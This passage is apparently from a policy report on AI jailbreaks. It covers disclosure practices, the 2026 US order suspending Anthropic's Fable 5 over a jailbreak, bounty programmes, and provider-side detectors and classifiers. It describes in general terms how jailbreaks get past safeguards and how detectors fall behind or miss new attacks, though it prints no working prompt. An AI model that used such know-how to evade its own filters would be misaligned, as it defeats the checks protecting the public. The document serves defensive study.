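Nobody appears to have tested the claim independently either, and there is some reason to doubt that the technique worked on every leading model. In June Pliny had posted what looked like a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information anyone could find. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but five days after Pliny's July announcement, the safety non-profit FAR.AI published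 its own test results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but failed to jailbreak Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They presumably didn't have Pliny's technique, so their results don't refute the claim, but they suggest that a jailbreak that worked on all four models would have been rare.

### The June order against Fable 5

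The bans Pliny feared had a recent precedent. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

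The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, gave only the company's "understanding" that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published later that month, says the order came after the government became aware of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the model's safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the same cause and adds that researchers at several other companies were involved, and that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The order was the first time the US had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

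Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The administration stressed that it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic found that the model had identified some software weaknesses and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Several older and weaker models could do the same, including one from a Chinese company. The Record reported that more than 100 security professionals signed an open letter warning the government about the harm the controls could do.

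The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Anthropic and CNAS both trace the ban to the Amazon report, while 0DIN, which tests models against a catalogue of known jailbreaks, says Pliny's public post helped bring it about. Anthropic and CNAS's account is the better one because Anthropic dealt with the government directly. The difference matters for Pliny's reasoning in July. If the ban followed a report that reached officials privately, keeping a jailbreak off X is no protection against another ban. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly when it learns of a significant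 jailbreak, so even a confidential report to the company may reach the same officials. Withholding a technique does give the company time to fix it before anyone has to decide whether the model should stay online, and CNAS says the order came because there was no immediate fix.

### Secrecy and confidential disclosure

People keep jailbreaks private for two reasons. The person on Telegram who wanted others to use Grok only in private groups hoped to keep a technique working by hiding it from the provider. A researcher who reports a jailbreak in confidence tells only the provider, in the hope that it will soon stop working. Moderators of public posts can't see the jailbreak in either case, but only hiding it from the provider prolongs misuse.

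At first, outsiders can't tell the two apart. An unpublished jailbreak works equally well whether or not its finder has written to OpenAI, and Pliny's followers had only Pliny's word for what would happen next. The two can also overlap. If someone finds a jailbreak that affects every leading model and confidentially reports it to only one company, that company may fix it while it still works on the other companies' models.

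Anthropic built the distinction into a scale for rating jailbreaks that it drafted after the June ban, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers cyberattacks and scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

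Anthropic explains that a public technique gets the full score on the last of these, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The scores add up to a level between 0 and 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated zero, however widely it has spread.

CNAS had proposed a similar measure called "diffusion". At the low end, one sophisticated team can reproduce the jailbreak, and at the high end, the prompt is openly available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has since drawn up a framework for rating AI jailbreaks generally. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the system security teams use to score software flaws. The framework also considers how easy a jailbreak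 is to discover. The forum is accepting comments until 21 December.

These scales make sense as measures of risk, since a technique known only to one researcher and a safety team is much less dangerous than the same technique posted on X. But if companies deal with the highest-rated jailbreaks first, a researcher whose confidential report has gone unanswered for months has an incentive to publish it, because publishing would raise the jailbreak's rating and could get a faster response.

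### How companies take reports

Unanswered reports are a problem. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager who has found universal jailbreaks (ones that work on a wide range of harmful requests), and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote an essay on disclosure for AI Frontiers in August 2026. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reports covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

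| Company | Where a researcher can report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks | The same; the researcher needs consent to publish even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no non-disclosure agreement; the researcher agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic |
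| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | No guarantee of action, and no way to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No stated process |
| Meta | None that the essay identifies | Any vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

Barton-Cooper wrote to the SpaceXAI address in October 2025, describing a universal jailbreak and including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also suspect that companies fear lawsuits, because a written report could help prove that a company had known about a danger.

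The essay's two writers report jailbreaks themselves, so they have an interest in better treatment for people who do. But their complaints about secrecy are specific and quote the programmes' terms. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's bounty terms clearly allow a researcher to warn another company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, although Anthropic's newer cyber programme does allow this. The essay attributes that programme's openness to the pressure Anthropic was under after the ban. This is plausible, since the weapons programme covers risks at least as grave and remains closed.

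Confidential reporting can work well when the provider has asked for it. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and took measures against them, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which draws on OpenAI's documentation. Few people have that standing with a provider, and even Gleave, whose organisation tests models for several developers, found that companies dispute how severe a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

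Software companies faced much the same problem decades ago. Since 1988 a US coordination centre, CERT/CC, has taken reports of software flaws, passed them to every affected company and published them once there is a fix. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, but it depends on the AI companies choosing to respond. CNAS would rather have two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, take in reports and authorise publication. That would get a report to officials and all the companies, but a researcher afraid of causing another ban might tell nobody.

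### The argument over open publication

The main argument for posting a jailbreak publicly is that it shows every provider what to fix. A post on X reaches Google and Meta as easily as OpenAI, with no application form or non-disclosure agreement. It also embarrasses the companies, which may get them to act sooner, and lets customers and governments see how well the safeguards work.

People who make this case often cite software security, where experts have long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic endorses that view in its notes on the draft scale. But responsible disclosure usually means giving the company time to fix the flaw first, so the precedent supports delayed publication much more than posting a working jailbreak the day a model is released.

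The comparison also depends on how easily companies can fix jailbreaks. In one respect, jailbreaks are easier to fix than software flaws, because a provider can update a model on its own servers and protect all its users at once, without waiting for them to install anything. But Anthropic says software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. Blocking one wording of a jailbreak may leave a close variant working, and one company's fix doesn't protect other companies' models.

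Some evidence suggests that providers learn from known jailbreaks. Microsoft tightened Designer after the Taylor Swift images made its weaknesses public. 0DIN found that the number of jailbreaks in its catalogue that still worked on Claude models fell from 130 to 91, and then to 11 on Fable 5. The drop could reflect stronger safeguards overall, and the catalogue may include techniques that never appeared in public. Providers can also find jailbreaks in their own traffic, so a technique that stops working soon after someone posts it might have stopped working anyway.

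Publishing a jailbreak technique doesn't guarantee that developers will fix the weakness it exploits. FAR.AI's researchers combined simple techniques that were already public and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the two models that failed their tests. The models' developers, Google and SpaceXAI, could also have read about those techniques.

Critics of open publication reply that a post also helps people who could not have found the technique themselves. Publishing a jailbreak for a mild request adds little, because beginners can often find one on their own. But even skilled testers need hours to get help with biological misuse, so a finished prompt could let someone succeed who would otherwise fail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. This is evidence that dangerous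 people want jailbreaks, though the essay doesn't establish that they learned from public posts.

Criminals also share jailbreaks without help from researchers. In June, ZeroFox saw a forum member give away a supposed Fable 5 jailbreak. If such jailbreaks work, a researcher's public post adds less to what experienced criminals already have, and it may be how the provider first learns of the method. The post could still reach many people who would never visit such a forum.

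Direct evidence of harm from a published jailbreak is scarce. After Pliny's June post, Anthropic reviewed recent use of its models and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous material. Reviewing use is the right way to check for harm, but Anthropic was examining its own product, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the ban.

The case for telling the provider first is strongest when a jailbreak gives access to something dangerous and hard to obtain elsewhere, and the provider will read the report and act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. The deadline keeps pressure on the company without making a working prompt public.

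Figures on how long companies take to fix jailbreaks would help settle the argument. If privately reported jailbreaks stopped working as quickly as published ones, researchers would have little reason to publish before a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to release these figures for each model, but for now the companies mostly keep them private.

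## Detection by the model provider at the point of use

A jailbreak does no harm until someone sends it to a model. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider receives every jailbreak sent to it, including those that users got through private messages. Provider-side detection means spotting jailbreaks in these requests, and it is the main alternative to moderating posts.

Changes by providers, such as OpenAI's November 2023 update and Microsoft's fixes to Designer, have made jailbreak techniques less effective regardless of where people learned them. But to detect jailbreaks as they arrive, a provider has to pick them out from a huge number of ordinary requests and keep up as jailbreaks change.

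### How a detector goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how long a detector stays accurate. They combined about 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. All the prompts were dated between February and December 2023.

The jailbreaks were less realistic, because privacy restrictions kept the researchers from using a provider's own traffic. They took about 900 from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after rechecking the labels. For the other 3,000, they simulated visitors to Jailbreak Chat by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day from archived copies of the site. Half of the draws imitated novices, who tend to pick the jailbreaks with the most votes, and half imitated experienced users, who pick those gaining votes fastest. The researchers then added a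 different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

A detector was trained on the first month of data and run unchanged on the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A detector learns what the jailbreaks in its training data look like, and users kept changing theirs as providers blocked the old ones. The change was gradual, and the detector's confidence in its answers slowly fell.

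The 5.5% of jailbreaks that the detector missed are probably the ones that matter most, because the older ones it still recognised were more likely to have stopped working on the model.

### Retraining a detector on its own labels

The Berkeley researchers used the detector itself to label new prompts, because paying people to label every one for weekly retraining would be far too expensive for a provider. Each week, the current detector sorted the new prompts into jailbreaks and harmless requests. The researchers added the labelled prompts to the training data as if every label were correct, then trained a new detector for the following week.

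This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. A detector trained one week could still recognise most of the next week's jailbreaks, including slightly altered ones, and training on the altered ones helped it recognise the next small change. The results depend on the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts the detector wrongly flags.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
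|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on human labels, but only when the first detector had enough training data. When the researchers trained the first detector on one week of data instead of a month, it could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, it missed 4.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining and 2.7% with weekly retraining, so monthly retraining on poor labels barely helped.

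Self-training also fails on really new kinds of jailbreak. The researchers tried two kinds of software-generated jailbreak that were not in the data, and the detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that had produced harmful answers. For such cases they built a second method, active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. It takes a prompt that has already drawn a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and tries that jailbreak with ten other harmful requests on a small test model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the new attacks. It was less accurate than the detector on familiar jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add the new examples to the detector's training data.

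These error rates are probably close to the best case. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks came from only 76 distinct texts, so the detector processed many of the texts more than once. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and wouldn't try to evade it. They tested only jailbreaks that work in a single message and with any harmful request. This excluded 1,036 FlowGPT prompts that served only one purpose, often long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content, although sexual content is a common reason for jailbreaking.

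### What a small error rate costs

False alarms are as much of a problem here as in scanning private messages, because jailbreaks are also rare. The Berkeley researchers found 54 jailbreaks among the WildChat prompts, or about 0.27%. The figure is rough and probably too low, because they examined only prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a small model.

Suppose a provider receives 100 million prompts a day. The first two rows below use the WildChat rate and the accuracy of the self-trained detector. The last row uses an invented rate of one in 100,000, for a provider that wants to find only the most dangerous jailbreaks.

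| Share of prompts that are jailbreaks | False positive rate | Jailbreaks caught per day | Harmless prompts flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 1% | about 273,000 | about 997,000 | 21% |
| 0.27% | 0.1% | about 273,000 | about 100,000 | 73% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 100,000 | 1% |

In the last row, the detector still catches 99.7% of the jailbreaks, but 99 out of 100 flags are wrong. If a person took one minute to check each flag, the provider would need more than 200 people working eight-hour days.

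The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. Banning every account after one flag would shut out about 100,000 innocent users a day, while most users would never notice if the provider only ran a slower, more accurate check. Providers can also look for accounts that trigger many flags, which are better evidence of misuse than a single flag. But some innocent users trigger more false alarms than others, such as a toxicologist, who may trigger the filter every working day.

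### Learning from a single example

Weekly retraining suits gradual change, but Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied what a provider can do about a new kind of jailbreak that it has seen only once. They observed that no defence had stopped every jailbreak and that people had publicly beaten many new defences within hours of release, so they proposed that providers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block everything similar.

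In one method, a language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of a single successful jailbreak, aimed at other harmful requests. The provider then trains a filter to distinguish the original and its imitations from ordinary prompts, using examples of both.

Peng and colleagues tested this on three models with six known types of jailbreak. After seeing one example of each type, their best filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for jailbreaks of the same type and by 93.6% for altered versions. It refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Across both tests, about 12% of the jailbreaks still worked when the filter had no imitations, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set.

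The experiment used models from 2024, and the researchers wrote the altered versions themselves, so it doesn't show how well the method would work against people determined to beat it. The provider also has to notice the first example, usually after the model has answered. This delay is acceptable if each answer does little damage or if an attacker needs a long series of them, but if one answer can cause a disaster, a filter trained the next day is too late. Peng and colleagues add that the method works best if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use techniques similar to those of malicious users.

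Anthropic took this approach when it trained a classifier after the Amazon report on Fable 5. The classifier was ready in less than three weeks, but few jailbreaks get as much attention as that one did. Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main channels 24 hours a day for jailbreak reports.

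### The filters on leading models

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates the filter's training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block.

The filter works in two stages. While the model is writing an answer, a simple program called a linear probe checks the model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content. This adds almost no computation, because the model already does those calculations to write the answer. If the probe flags something, a separate AI model reads the question and answer together, since an answer can look harmless without the question. The system stops the answer if the two scores combined are too high.

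Anthropic ran this system in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. At 100 million requests a day, that would be 50,000 refusals, some of which would be correct.

The researchers compare the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate of the system Anthropic had described a year earlier. This overstates the improvement, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The reduction in computing is much clearer. The new system needs 3.5% as much as the older version, which makes it practical for a provider to check every exchange.

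Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the filter. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one jailbreak that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, and none that did so for all eight. Attackers had found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

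A provider may accept far more false alarms when a single miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Fable 5 in June with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. The system passed these questions to a less capable model, so people who wanted help understanding a lab result still got an answer, but a weaker one. In August the company rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it, which reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

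### Where banned users got their methods

Providers also ban the people behind the requests. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. This total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where the company doesn't offer its service, so it doesn't show how many accounts were banned for jailbreaking. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques.

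The clearest evidence that banned or blocked users had copied public jailbreaks comes from Google. In January 2025 its threat analysts reported a "handful" of cases in which people tried publicly known jailbreak prompts on Gemini, according to Computer Weekly. In one case, a skilled hacking group of the kind that usually works for a government pasted in public prompts and added basic instructions for writing code. Gemini supplied one simple piece of code and refused the next request. Fortune (2025), covering the same Google report, describes a group trying several public jailbreak prompts in turn.

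So even well-resourced attackers sometimes take jailbreaks from public posts. But Google could trace these prompts because they were public. If another group had used a private jailbreak, Google might have missed it, or noticed the request without knowing where the technique came from. Google's cases therefore can't show what share of attackers got their jailbreaks from public posts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes how attackers got access and software in much more detail than how they learned to word their requests. Several used stolen API keys, and some used attack software that anyone can download, such as PentAGI. A French-speaking activist who attacked political parties used only stolen keys for a month, mixing their requests with those of the keys' real owners. When access is stolen or resold, a provider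 may recognise a harmful request but blame the wrong customer.

In that report, Anthropic found almost no misuse of Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason, but the models had been out for less than three months and were offline for part of that time. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detected.

A user banned by one company can go to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, so each provider sees only part of what an attacker does. Anthropic shares some of its findings with other companies and the authorities, and uses what it learns from each investigation in its detection systems. For anyone who can easily open a new account, this detection work matters more than the ban.

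### Whether providers still need public posts

Providers probably don't need public posts much to detect familiar kinds of jailbreak. Their own traffic contains the latest variations, and a detector that retrains itself can keep up with gradual changes.

Public posts are more useful when a jailbreak is unlike earlier ones. The Berkeley detector missed most of the attacks that didn't resemble its training data, even though it received all of them. A provider can learn what to look for from a post labelled as a jailbreak, and the comments often show whether it works. Rapid response can then start from that single example. The Berkeley researchers relied on public posts and votes to build their detector.

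Removing public posts could therefore make it somewhat harder for providers to find jailbreaks, depending on when and how platforms remove them. A provider needs to see a jailbreak only once, but a post has to stay up for new users to keep finding it. If Reddit sent OpenAI a copy of a post before deleting it, OpenAI would still have the jailbreak after the public lost access. Closing a whole forum, however, would also deprive the provider of anything members would have posted there later.

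Some of those later posts will appear elsewhere. Providers and security firms can join many Discord servers and Telegram groups, and ZeroFox found people discussing and offering jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 on a Telegram channel in June 2026. Researchers also report some jailbreaks in confidence. Providers that have no proper way to receive confidential reports, or that have little traffic, lose more when public posts disappear.

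Nobody seems to have measured how much providers would lose. Providers could check whether their first example of each jailbreak they have blocked came from their own traffic, a report or a public post, but they don't appear to publish this.

### Rare techniques and innocent-looking requests

A jailbreak that few people use is the hardest to detect. The Berkeley researchers accept that active monitoring may miss a new jailbreak at first, because they expect to catch it soon if it becomes popular. A technique that five people use twice a month gives a provider far fewer chances to detect it. Groups therefore have another reason to keep a working jailbreak private, and provider-side detection misses some of the same jailbreaks that public moderation misses.

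Some misuse also consists of requests that each look innocent. Anthropic banned an account that a French advertising agency had used to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news websites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Rewriting a news story is an ordinary editing task, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time would be unlikely to block it. Investigators connected the websites to the account through their shared hosting systems. In another case, a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, Anthropic began investigating only after a tip from an outside research group.

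The same difficulty arises in science, where Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. A provider can respond by blocking more research, as Anthropic did in June, or by verifying users' identities and giving approved scientists wider access. Verification helps honest researchers, but they have to give up some anonymity.

Privacy limits detection too. Software has to examine every user's requests, including questions about their health or marriage. This is easier to defend than scanning messages between two friends, because the user has chosen to send the text to the provider and the model has to process it anyway. But false alarms can expose harmless conversations to human reviewers, and a provider that looks for patterns over several weeks, instead of checking only single requests, has to keep every user's conversations for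 that long.

### Open-weight models

Provider-side detection doesn't work on open-weight models that people run on their own computers, and users can leave out any filter that came with the model. Companies that host open-weight models could run filters, but users who object can switch hosts or download the model.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, compared the two on a fixed set of benchmarks. By that measure, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier (HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*). In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*).

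Both comparisons measure general ability, so the gap could be longer or shorter for a particular kind of misuse. But if the estimate is roughly right, a perfect filter on Claude or ChatGPT would keep a new ability from determined attackers for only a few months. That delay can still be valuable, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders could use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a model of similar strength. The filter would also continue to stop people who lack the hardware or patience to run their own model.

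Providers have already lost the advantage of detecting misuse at the point of use for fake sexual images, because people such as the 4chan users who targeted Olympic athletes no longer need a provider's model.
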